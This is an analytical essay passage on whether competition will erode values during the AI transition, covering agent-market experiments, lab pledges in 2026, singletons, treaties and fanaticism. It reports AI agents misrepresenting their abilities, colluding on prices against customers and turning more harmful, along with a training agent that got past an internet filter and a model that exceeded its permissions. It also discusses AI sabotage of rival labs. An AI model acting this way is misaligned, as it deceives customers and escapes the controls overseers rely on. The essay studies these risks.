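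One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other had no fines but charged agents for each token, or small chunk of text, they wrote. An agent that wrote 300 tokens lost 200 units a round and was bankrupt after six rounds. Agents came to write about half as much, and some of the surviving instructions were to be "a silent calculator". Accuracy fell to 10%.

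In the comparison group, Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could have been chance. The rewording by itself may therefore have favoured careful work. If so, the market that charged for text outweighed that tendency.

That market paid the same for right and wrong answers, so its rules didn't favour mistakes. Accuracy collapsed because these agents needed to write out their working to get answers right, and writing had become expensive. Values such as honesty or caution could disappear in the same way if they take extra computation, because customers who only want a cheaper service may select against them without knowing it. Fining wrong answers produced accurate agents, but this requires somebody who can check the answers, which is much easier in arithmetic than in legal advice.

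In other recent experiments covered by Pilgrim and colleagues, AI systems developed worse traits. Ying and colleagues (2026) let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions, and the agents learned to win by misrepresenting their abilities. El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience's approval, and the models also behaved more harmfully. In a study by Tian (2026), agents learned to cooperate at customers' expense by coordinating prices.

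None of these results shows selection changing a final value. In both experiments with generations of agents, the underlying model stayed the same and only its strategies or instructions evolved. Even so, a few rounds of competition greatly changed the agents' behaviour, which is what customers deal with.

### When AI systems make the culture

AI systems could also change what people value, by writing and selecting what people read, watch and hear. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could gradually lose its influence over society's main systems, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile takeover. In their view, culture would lose its tie to human interests once AI systems made and spread most of it.

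Until now, ideas have lasted only if people passed them on. A song is forgotten if nobody enjoys singing it, and a creed dies out if it kills all its followers. These limits are loose, as the long persistence of hatred in German towns suggests. If one AI system writes a story, another recommends it and a third learns from it, the story can spread without any person liking it or benefiting from it.

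*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and others like it for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is a lot to assume, since people who see their influence shrinking may try to stop the progress. Boudry and Friederich, writing about culture in general, say people have come to steer their traditions more deliberately over the past few centuries, so ideas no longer spread as blindly as they did. This also counts against the scenario.

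People often choose what holds their attention over what they would want on reflection, and an AI system can find out what holds it by testing a thousand versions of a message. But people have some control as long as they are the audience and pay for the content. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for culture to drift away from people's interests, but they don't show that it has happened. Reformers have a practical reason to care about the rules by which AI systems recommend and write things, because those rules may soon influence more people than any meeting of party activists.

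### What developers did under pressure in 2026

Developers face selection too, because one that falls behind can lose customers and investors. When a developer changes course, competition may have changed its final values, its policies or only its public statements.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was a substantive policy change, because the old rule would have required a pause in some situations where the new one doesn't. Competition is the likely cause, since the new rule depends on how far ahead the company is.

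It is much harder to say whether Anthropic's final values changed. A company that cared deeply about safety might decide that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals, but one that cared only about winning would give the same explanation. Anthropic's later behaviour is some evidence that it still makes sacrifices for safety. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This was far less than a halt to development, but the company did not need a pledge to stop all development in order to do it.

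Military customers have also pressed developers to relax their limits on how armies may use AI. A developer that refuses may lose the contract to a company with fewer limits. The army then gets a less restricted system even though neither company has changed its policy.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI paused training and much other work with its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. That month OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, as Reuters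 reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These actions were costly, so competition doesn't force a leading developer to release whatever it has built. But they don't prove that OpenAI put safety above profit, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and a company can lose more from a disaster than from a delay. Boudry could fairly count the shelved model as a case of domestication, since OpenAI saw a bad trait and held the model back, as a breeder would an animal. OpenAI also presented the pause as temporary, saying it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

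In these cases, competition clearly weakened one written commitment but didn't prevent several expensive delays. We can't directly observe what a company values for its own sake, but Anthropic's new rule offers a partial test. If Anthropic gained a significant lead, lacked adequate safeguards and still didn't pause, it could no longer reasonably blame competition.

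## Whether one actor's decisive lead would end the selection

A developer's lead affects more than its policy on pauses. A company or country far enough ahead might be able to stop its rivals from ever catching up, which would end the competition the sceptic expects to continue.

### What a decisive lead would do to values

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes the idea from Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without using it. For example, a queen whose army could defeat all her neighbours at once has it even if she never attacks.

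If she conquers them, the result is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent threats to its own rule and control matters such as taxes and the division of territory. That body could be a dictator, an elected world parliament, or a superintelligent machine that keeps the peace and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom also counts a moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people followed it, everyone else would gain by joining, so the whole world might adopt it without a war.

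Once a single actor controls everything, selection between actors stops, and all of the winner's values spread, including those that had nothing to do with its victory. Suppose three countries are racing to build an AI system that would give the first to finish control over the others. One tests its system for six months, another tests for two, and the third wins by not testing at all. The sceptic would be right that the race selected for carelessness. But the third country's state religion and harsh view of criminals would also spread, although they didn't help it win, and the reformer would be right about those.

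If the winner had skipped the tests only because it was afraid of losing, it might start testing again once no rival was close behind. By then, though, an untested system might already be running the country.

If a singleton goes wrong, the whole civilisation goes wrong with it, and nobody outside can correct its mistakes. Bostrom contrasts this with the present, when people can emigrate from a state that goes wrong, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and better-run countries can inspire its reformers.

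### How a small lead could grow

If two economies both grow at 3% a year and one is 10% larger, it will still be 10% larger after a century. According to Forethought, growth has been roughly like this in recent history, with output doubling about every 30 years.

AI could change the pattern because factories can make robots and computer chips, but not people. An economy that ran on machines could spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. In a simple version of this idea, growth is proportional to the square of output:

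dY/dt = kY²

Y is output and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate is therefore k × Y, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The solution is

1/Y(t) = 1/Y(0) − kt

Suppose the follower starts with an output of 1 and the leader with 1.1. When the follower has grown tenfold, its 1/Y has fallen from 1 to 0.1, so kt is 0.9. The leader's 1/Y has fallen by the same amount, from about 0.909 to about 0.009, so its output is 110. The leader started 10% ahead and now produces eleven times as much as the follower.

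| Follower's output | Leader's output with ordinary exponential growth | Leader's output with growth proportional to the square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 |

Most of the gap opens near the end. The equation can't hold for long after that, because it gives the leader infinite output when the follower reaches 11. The result also depends heavily on the square. If the percentage growth rate rose only with the square root of output, the leader would be about 37% ahead when the follower had grown tenfold. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

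Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, their bloc would be three times as large and would pull ahead. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought finds this plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

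Copying is a bigger obstacle to a decisive lead. Followers don't have to repeat the leader's research. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model partly on training methods that American companies had developed. The leader's own businesses would also spread its technology. An American AI system might earn the most by showing workers in a German factory how to build better robots on German machines, but those robots would then be in Germany.

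To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales and accept slower growth at first. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it tried, but is unsure whether it would try. Many Americans would dislike making everyone poorer to shut out friendly democracies. A group that had seized power might not mind, nor might an alliance that saw its rivals as ideological enemies. Political values could therefore affect whether anyone turns a lead into domination, which gives some support to the reformer's view.

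Forethought also considers a single company that has $1 trillion of machines and factories and expects to keep its monopoly on the best AI for nine months. If these doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If doubling took a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought at first thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later found fast doubling more plausible because better software might improve AI greatly before the industrial growth began.

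### How large the leads are now

So far no developer has kept a long lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. First place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

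These numbers make the race look closer than it was, because the new leading model sometimes comes from the same company as the old one. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and took the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 157.9 in March. Still, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 less than seven weeks later, and its difference from GPT-5.5 Pro is well within the margin of error.

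Followers without a leading laboratory aren't far behind either. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with those that companies keep to themselves. The downloadable models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with the three months found in 2025. The gap between American and Chinese models is wider. In an Epoch AI comparison with data up to December 2025, every leading model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models were four to 14 months behind, averaging seven.

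A four-month lead can be a minor advantage or a decisive strategic one, depending on how fast AI improves. Suppose we could measure how much useful work each developer's AI can do, and the follower always reaches the leader's level four months later. If this amount doubles every year, the follower's AI can do 79% as much work as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the follower's AI can do a sixteenth as much, and if it doubles every week, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

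Weekly doubling would need a much faster way of improving AI. Companies commonly spend three to six months training a new model, so a developer with a four-month lead is about one round of training ahead. More chips and power stations also take months or years to build. Larger training runs bring diminishing returns, since each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the previous resources. But an AI system might learn to improve itself without being retrained from scratch, as people learn new skills without growing a new brain. A close race today is therefore only moderate evidence that the race will stay close. The index also covers mostly released models, so a company could have a bigger lead with models it hasn't released.

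### One winner or many

The best reason to expect many rivals to remain is that the others can see a leader emerging and ally against it. Suppose one AI developer has 30% of the world's power and three others have 25%, 25% and 20%. The leader could defeat any one of them, but together they have 70%. European governments allied against Napoleon for this reason, and people who play strategy games with friends soon learn to do the same. To prevail, the leader would have to grow too fast for an alliance to form, or hide its strength until an alliance could no longer stop it.

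It could also sabotage its rivals, for example by breaking into their computers and damaging the models they were training. This might take only a few weeks, whereas winning elections or buying most of the world's chips would take much longer. Success would depend on whether AI helped attackers more than defenders, which nobody can yet say with confidence.

Having many rivals would make some mistakes less serious. If the first powerful AI system in a singleton has the wrong goals, nobody gets a second attempt. Among many systems of similar strength, the others could restrain a dangerous one, much as the police restrain criminals, provided that attack isn't far easier than defence. Roughly equal power was also the first of Millidge's conditions for competition to produce values like ours. But selection would continue among these systems, so the values people first gave them might not last.

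People who work on safety face an awkward choice, because the security measures that stop a dangerous AI system from overpowering everyone would also stop a well-meaning one from disarming its dangerous rivals. Somebody who feared a bad singleton could want a closer race, which would give the leader less time to pull away, but competitors would also have less time to test their systems.

In 2005 Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. He pointed to the long trend from bands of foragers to cities, nations and international organisations. The fall in the number of European states fits that trend, but conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945, and many states remain. Several rivals seem more likely than one winner in the first years of the transition, given the evidence about current leads, though a merger or victory could still come later.

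### Who inherits the winner's power

Even if one country did win, its people's values wouldn't necessarily prevail. A coup normally requires the cooperation of thousands of people, including officers, clerks and power station staff. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a handful of people could be enough. Forethought suggests that such a group might then use these systems to run the government and much of the economy, and could block any trade that helped other countries catch up. The same could happen inside a company, where fewer people need to agree.

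The effect of the number of fanatics would depend on how the winning country was governed. Suppose 6% of its people are fanatics. In a parliament that reflected the voters, fanatics would have about 6% of the seats and would usually lose the vote. If one person drawn at random took over, there would be a 6% chance that a fanatic held all the power, and otherwise fanatics would have none. A programme that halved the number of fanatics would reduce that chance to 3%.

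However, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that people who seek dictatorial power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that fanatics may also be unusually good at seizing it. The average voter's beliefs would then matter much less than those of the people who could give orders to the most capable AI systems. The reformer's party activists might still matter if their politics influenced who could give those orders and whether anyone could check them.

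A ruler with a short period of control could use it to gain a longer one. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity, and gives the example of a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. The first ten periods would total 10,230 years.

If the government had a 10% chance of falling in each of ten periods, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving them all. But if that risk started at 10% and halved each period, its chance of never falling would be about 81%. A ruler could therefore last without perfect security at the start if security improved fast enough. The most important choices might come while the new order still looked temporary.

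### Rivalry inside a singleton

The sceptic can also reply that a singleton still contains competing parts. Ministries compete for money, companies for customers and AI systems for computing power. Suppose a world government gives more computing power to whichever AI systems ask for it most persuasively. After many rounds, systems that were good at asking would do most of its work. The government would still have no rivals, but like the devout shipping family with its hired managers, it might no longer serve its founders' purposes.

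A singleton could try to forbid all internal competition, but then its offices would have little reason to stay efficient, and an order with no rivals could slowly decay. Bostrom suggests that it could instead change the conditions for success so that the traits it wanted were the ones that spread. For example, it might reward AI systems for returning computing power they didn't need, or close any office that hid its mistakes. Ordinary competitors can't do this because they don't set the conditions they compete under.

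Regular audits could also keep a greedy office small. By the log-odds formula, an office with 1% of the budget and an edge of 2 percentage points a year would have half the budget in about 230 years. If auditors cut it back to 1% every ten years, it would never have more than about 1.2%. But the auditors would have to detect the greed, which is hard when it is slight, as in Ely and Szentes's model. They would also have to keep the founders' values themselves.

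The winners could also turn on each other. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds only two people would be left. Fear of this might keep the first 51 from starting. If it didn't, each round would be a new contest that favoured people who were good at joining the next majority. A single country could avoid the problem if its government was strong enough to stop any group from breaking away.

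Distance would make this harder. Under Bostrom's definition, a government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. News of a rebellion at the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and any response would take at least as long to arrive, so the rebels would have more than eight years to prepare for it. To keep the colonists loyal, the government would have to rely mostly on the values it had given them before they left.

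## Whether agreements or defensible territory would end the selection

If no government can hold distant colonies by force, groups with different values may have to live side by side for a very long time. All of those values could last if the groups agreed to stop competing, or even without an agreement if no group could take what another already held.

### Why a peace treaty isn't enough

Suppose two countries each control half the world's resources, and they sign and keep a treaty never to fight. One invests heavily and grows at 3% a year. The other spends more on festivals and grows at 2%. After 500 years the festival country is about 20,000 times as rich as it was at the start, but it controls less than 1% of the world's resources. Selection has removed almost all of its influence even though the treaty held.

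The people there may not mind, since they are richer than ever. But they would mind if their share determined how much of space they could settle, or if the other country broke the treaty. By then it could afford an army more than a hundred times as large as theirs.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a much faster version in his essay series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). Almost all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, so a country that collected most of it would have roughly a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives. A country with a temporary lead in technology could capture that energy and then permanently outgrow everyone else without any military action, so a treaty that banned only fighting would allow it.

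To stop selection on values as well as war, an agreement would have to do four things:

- limit growth, or divide resources in advance
- verify that everyone complies
- bind the signatories' successors
- deal with actors that refuse to sign

Dividing resources is probably easier than limiting growth. If the two countries had agreed that each would own half the stars, the festival country could arrive late and still get its half. A limit on growth would need inspectors in every factory and laboratory, and it would make both countries poorer. But it is hard to divide things fairly before anyone knows what they are. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. They later quarrelled over the Spice Islands because nobody had settled where the line ran on the other side of the world.

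Verification has to be good enough that a country would expect to lose by cheating. Suppose a country gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if the others catch it. On average, it loses by cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeds 25%. But if a secret AI project would give the cheater a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could impose the penalty afterwards, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

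People who sign an agreement may have successors who want different things. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let German princes choose whether their territories would be Catholic or Lutheran. It made no provision for Calvinist rulers, who became more common over the following decades. When the archbishop of Cologne turned Protestant in the 1580s and tried to keep his lands, it took a war to remove him, and a far larger war began in 1618.

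MacAskill thinks AI could bind successors much more tightly. Two countries could design all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and each could check the other's systems by reading their internal computations. If a later president ordered an invasion, her own army would refuse. MacAskill says this would be possible in principle, given future advances in understanding how AI systems work. Both countries might want such a treaty because war and economic conflict waste resources. The treaty would still depend on the AI systems keeping their original goals.

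Even a well-enforced agreement could eventually collapse. MacAskill notes in a footnote that an arrangement can last forever only if its yearly risk of ending falls fast enough as it ages. The table compares three invented treaties, each ten years old.

| How the yearly risk changes | Risk at age 10 | Risk at age 100 | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1% | 1% | About 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting another thousand years |
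| Falls in proportion to age | 1% | 0.1% | 25% chance of reaching age ten million, but certain to end eventually |
| Falls with the square of age | 1% | 0.01% | 90% chance of never ending |

Actors that refuse to sign an agreement could undo it. If the signatories limit themselves to 2% growth a year, and a group outside the agreement starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows at 5%, then by the log-odds formula that group would match all the signatories combined in about 150 years. An agreement that restrains only its members therefore favours whoever stays out. The members could offer some outsiders a share worth having, but locust-like actors gain nothing from a truce, so the members would have to restrain them by force.

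### What it costs to suppress competition

Carlsmith worries about the force needed to restrain outsiders. He considers measures including limits on settling space, reproduction, technical progress and military power, and a ban on creating agents with certain values. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Whoever enforced such rules would have to decide which new groups might become dangerous before those groups had done anything wrong, and a government with that power could easily decide that its critics were dangerous too.

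An arrangement that ended the competition might also govern badly. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies that do poor work and keep out anyone who would do better. A world run this way could stop learning and experimenting, and a mistaken moral view could last because nobody was allowed to live by another.

Carlsmith also warns that people who call for central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and then get a different one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a competitive world would be worth 40, a well-run controlled world 100, and a tyranny 0. Control is then the better bet if it has more than a 40% chance of going well. But if the tyranny would be worth minus 100, as bad as the well-run world is good, that chance has to be above 70%. Anyone who takes agential s-risks seriously should therefore demand much stronger safeguards before supporting a power that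 could suppress all competition.

People may still have reason to restrain competition. Carlsmith points out that we may need some of the same powers for other reasons. For example, most people would want somebody to stop a sadist from creating minds to torture them. If such a power will exist anyway, using it to restrain locust-like actors adds less danger than creating it for that purpose alone.

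One way to reduce the danger is to make new global arrangements explicitly temporary, as MacAskill suggests. He also suggests rules on using resources in space that would apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. But an agreement that expires can't bind distant successors, and selection could resume as soon as it ended. A temporary authority might also make itself permanent before its term ended, as in MacAskill's example of the ten-year world government.

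Restraint could also fail if a civilisation that had limited its own growth and armies met an alien civilisation that hadn't. Carlsmith accepts that the restrained civilisation would probably lose, but he guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is close enough to matter.

### Territory that nobody can take

Defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, could protect different values without a central power. MacAskill notes that people often confuse it with having weapons that protect rather than destroy. Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive, but they favour defence, because even a much stronger country doesn't want to suffer a nuclear attack.

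In the past such advantages didn't last. Castles and trenches protected defenders for a while, until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks the advantage could be permanent in space, and gives several reasons:

- An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, and the defender could probably see them coming long before they arrived.
- The defender could keep moving its most valuable equipment at random, so the attacker would only know where it had been years earlier.
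- The defender could surround its star system with dust. At close to the speed of light, hitting even a speck of dust causes a violent explosion, so attackers would have to slow down.
- The defender could threaten to destroy everything it owned, which would leave the attacker with nothing to gain.

Carlsmith thinks star systems probably favour defenders, but he isn't confident, and he is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defenders would win in space. Nobody has fought over a star system, and many defences in history seemed unbeatable until somebody invented a better weapon.

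Some of MacAskill's reasons also depend on what the attacker wants. A defender's threat to destroy its own star system would deter an attacker that wanted the resources, but not one that wanted the defenders dead. Attackers might not need to send ships, since they could transmit hostile software by radio at the speed of light. The AI transition will also begin on Earth, where a missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. Strong defences around distant stars would not help a group that had already lost everything on Earth.

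If defenders do have the advantage, though, rivals would have little reason to try to conquer each other. This partly answers the reader of Forethought's summary who expected long-lived rivals to fight until one wiped out the rest. Growth wouldn't change the rivals' shares much either once every star had an owner, because they could expand only by purchase or gift.

Values could still change inside each territory. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how rulers could prevent this. For example, if Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also use the AI-enforced institutions described earlier to preserve a constitution, or design new citizens who sincerely supported the regime, so that it would hardly need to spy on them. A religious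 zealot might alter his own mind so that, unlike Althaus's "Bayesian Nazi", he would keep his faith whatever the evidence.

These methods work only for rulers who want to use them. A society with safe borders could still hear a neighbour's ideas and adopt them, so MacAskill doesn't count defence dominance alone as lock-in. Defence dominance would end selection by conquest and most selection by growth, but drift and persuasion could continue. Many people would welcome that, because a society could then change its values without being defeated in war.

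### Who gets the stars first

If owners can hold their star systems forever, it matters a great deal who gets them first. MacAskill considers a "finders keepers" rule, which would favour whoever had the most power when settlement began, and an auction, which would favour the richest. A formal procedure could instead follow a moral principle, but that principle might be wrong.

The choice could come soon after an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought, a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to launch small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots that would build industry on arrival.

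Dividing the stars equally among everyone on Earth, which may seem fairest, could give fanatics more than an auction would. The governments that Althaus and his co-authors class as clearly fanatical control about 0.5% of the world's output, so they could afford roughly that share at auction. If 6 to 12% of people were fanatics, equal shares would give them 6 to 12% of the stars. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because fanatics under other governments have money too, and the 6 to 12% estimate is probably too high. But with equal shares and safe borders, a programme that halved the number of fanatics before the division would also permanently halve their territory, much as it would if everyone could copy the winning strategy.

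MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. His estimate therefore implies that more than a sixth of the total variance depends on events like these, which determine such things as who rules, what institutions they build and how they divide space.

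If variance fell by a third, its square root, which is closer to the everyday sense of spread, would fall by only about 18%. The estimate is also an average, so it is compatible with a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. MacAskill presents it as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model. But even a much smaller number would be enough to refute the view that only extinction can have lasting effects.

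### Pledges and talks in 2026

By late November 2026, governments and companies had reached no agreement that came close to halting selection. Most of their agreements were meant to address more immediate dangers, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not halting it.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

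The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the frontier lab employees' open letter doesn't call for a pause. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination. The signatories' problem resembles that of the fish farmers with their filters. No single company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

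Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This is the most promising of the 2026 pledges on verification, because evaluators inside a company could see much more than outsiders who test its finished products, but it covers only companies that volunteer.

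Later that month Donald Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court. The American government has stronger powers over domestic companies. Fortune reported, for example, that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But those powers don't extend to Chinese developers.

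In September the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could help each country make its own systems safer, but it wouldn't let either inspect the other's.

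Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

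This agreement would be hard to keep under pressure. An army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't, and an analyst told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents. If each side suspected the other of cheating, both would have a reason to let machines decide. Human judgement in war could then disappear through value erosion, even though both governments wanted to keep it.

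| Pledge or talks | Verifies compliance | Binds successors | Limits growth or divides resources | Deals with refusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Asks for tools | No | Asks for a way to control the pace of AI research | Asks for an international effort |
| Amodei's proposal | Partly, at companies that accept evaluators | No | Proposes coordination on pace | Proposes global cooperation |
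| White House accord | Partly, through auditors | No | No | No |
| US-China dialogue | Shares testing methods, without inspections | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen military agreement | No method announced | No | No | No |

Modest talks can lead to firmer limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles nine years later, in 1972. But each could check the other's missile silos by satellite, and satellite images don't show what AI models a data centre is being used to train. AI is also progressing so fast that nine years is a long time to wait for an agreement.

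For now, the American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and Trump, quoted by VOA, opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A pact to limit growth or divide resources would require each country to give up the advantage it is now trying to gain.

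## Whether competition favours or removes fanatical movements

Since no agreement is close to halting competition, the sceptic at the foundation could argue that competition will remove fanatical movements, because movements that reject evidence and hate outsiders would lose to open-minded rivals. Nobody would then need a programme to reduce their number. But competition could also favour fanatics, because they make great sacrifices for their cause and accept few limits on how they fight. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists reasons on both sides and considers fanaticism more likely to die out than to take over the world.

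Most of those reasons come from human history, in which a movement's strength was limited by what its members would do for it. Some may stop applying once AI systems do the fighting, research and other work.

### What holds fanatics back

Fanatical movements start far behind in AI. Liberal democracies produce about 75% of the world's output, and Althaus and his co-authors think it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up. The Taliban, for example, regularly cut off the internet in large parts of Afghanistan to prevent immorality. But a fanatic could gain control of the American lead by taking power there. One reader of their essay thought the United States would by default stop being a liberal democracy if it won the AI race, because a chief executive or a company board would control the winning systems.

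Fanatics also struggle to keep allies. Communists, religious fundamentalists and nationalists usually see each other as enemies, and they see moderates as weak or corrupt. They can cooperate for a while, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years. Their difficulty keeping allies would probably remain a handicap after the AI transition, because weaker actors could still ally against a leader who frightened them all.

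Dogma leads to bad decisions too. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". The Islamic State (ISIS) wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of no strategic importance, because of a prophecy that the final battle would take place there. Yet a regime can keep dogma away from the work that matters most to its power, as Nazi Germany did with the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

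AI could make dogma a greater disadvantage. A ruler who insists that his AI systems agree with his holy book will get worse advice than a rival who wants accurate answers. But his systems might learn to repeat the creed to him while using ordinary evidence to plan his factories, which would make the disadvantage much smaller.

The loss of talented people is the handicap most likely to fade. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped its enemies. A regime with an AI system as good as the best physicists would have little need for human physicists, and it could get such a system by stealing a copy.

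### Whether democracies win more wars

The history of war offers a rough test of whether open societies make better decisions. In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) compared how different kinds of government had done in wars between states since 1816. Democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started, or 93%, while dictatorships won 60% of theirs. Their explanation is that elected leaders choose their wars carefully because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative in battle.

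Fifteen wars is a small number, and two more defeats would have lowered the democracies' win rate to 80%. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) reanalysed the data, including wars that ended in a draw and separating states that joined a war later from those that started it or were its first targets. Democracies were then no longer significantly more likely to win. He also argued that domestic politics can push elected leaders into wars they doubt they can win, as when Lyndon Johnson escalated in Vietnam in 1965. Reiter and Stam defended their findings in a published exchange with Downes, and the question remains open.

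The numbers are even weaker evidence about fanatics, because most dictatorships aren't fanatical. The Second World War isn't clear evidence either, since Stalin's Soviet Union was on the winning side.

Even if Reiter and Stam are right, the democratic advantage may not last. Soldiers' initiative stops mattering when machines do the fighting. Voters may also care less about a lost war if none of their children died in it, and their leaders could then be less careful.

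### What devotion is worth

Fanatics' best-known advantage is that many of them will work, obey and even die for the cause. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested a related idea, that groups last longer when they demand more of their members, on 83 religious and secular communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Every commune had to stop people from eating shared meals without doing their share of the work. Strict demands, such as giving up alcohol, private property or contact with outsiders, could help because someone who only wanted free meals would probably not put up with them for long.

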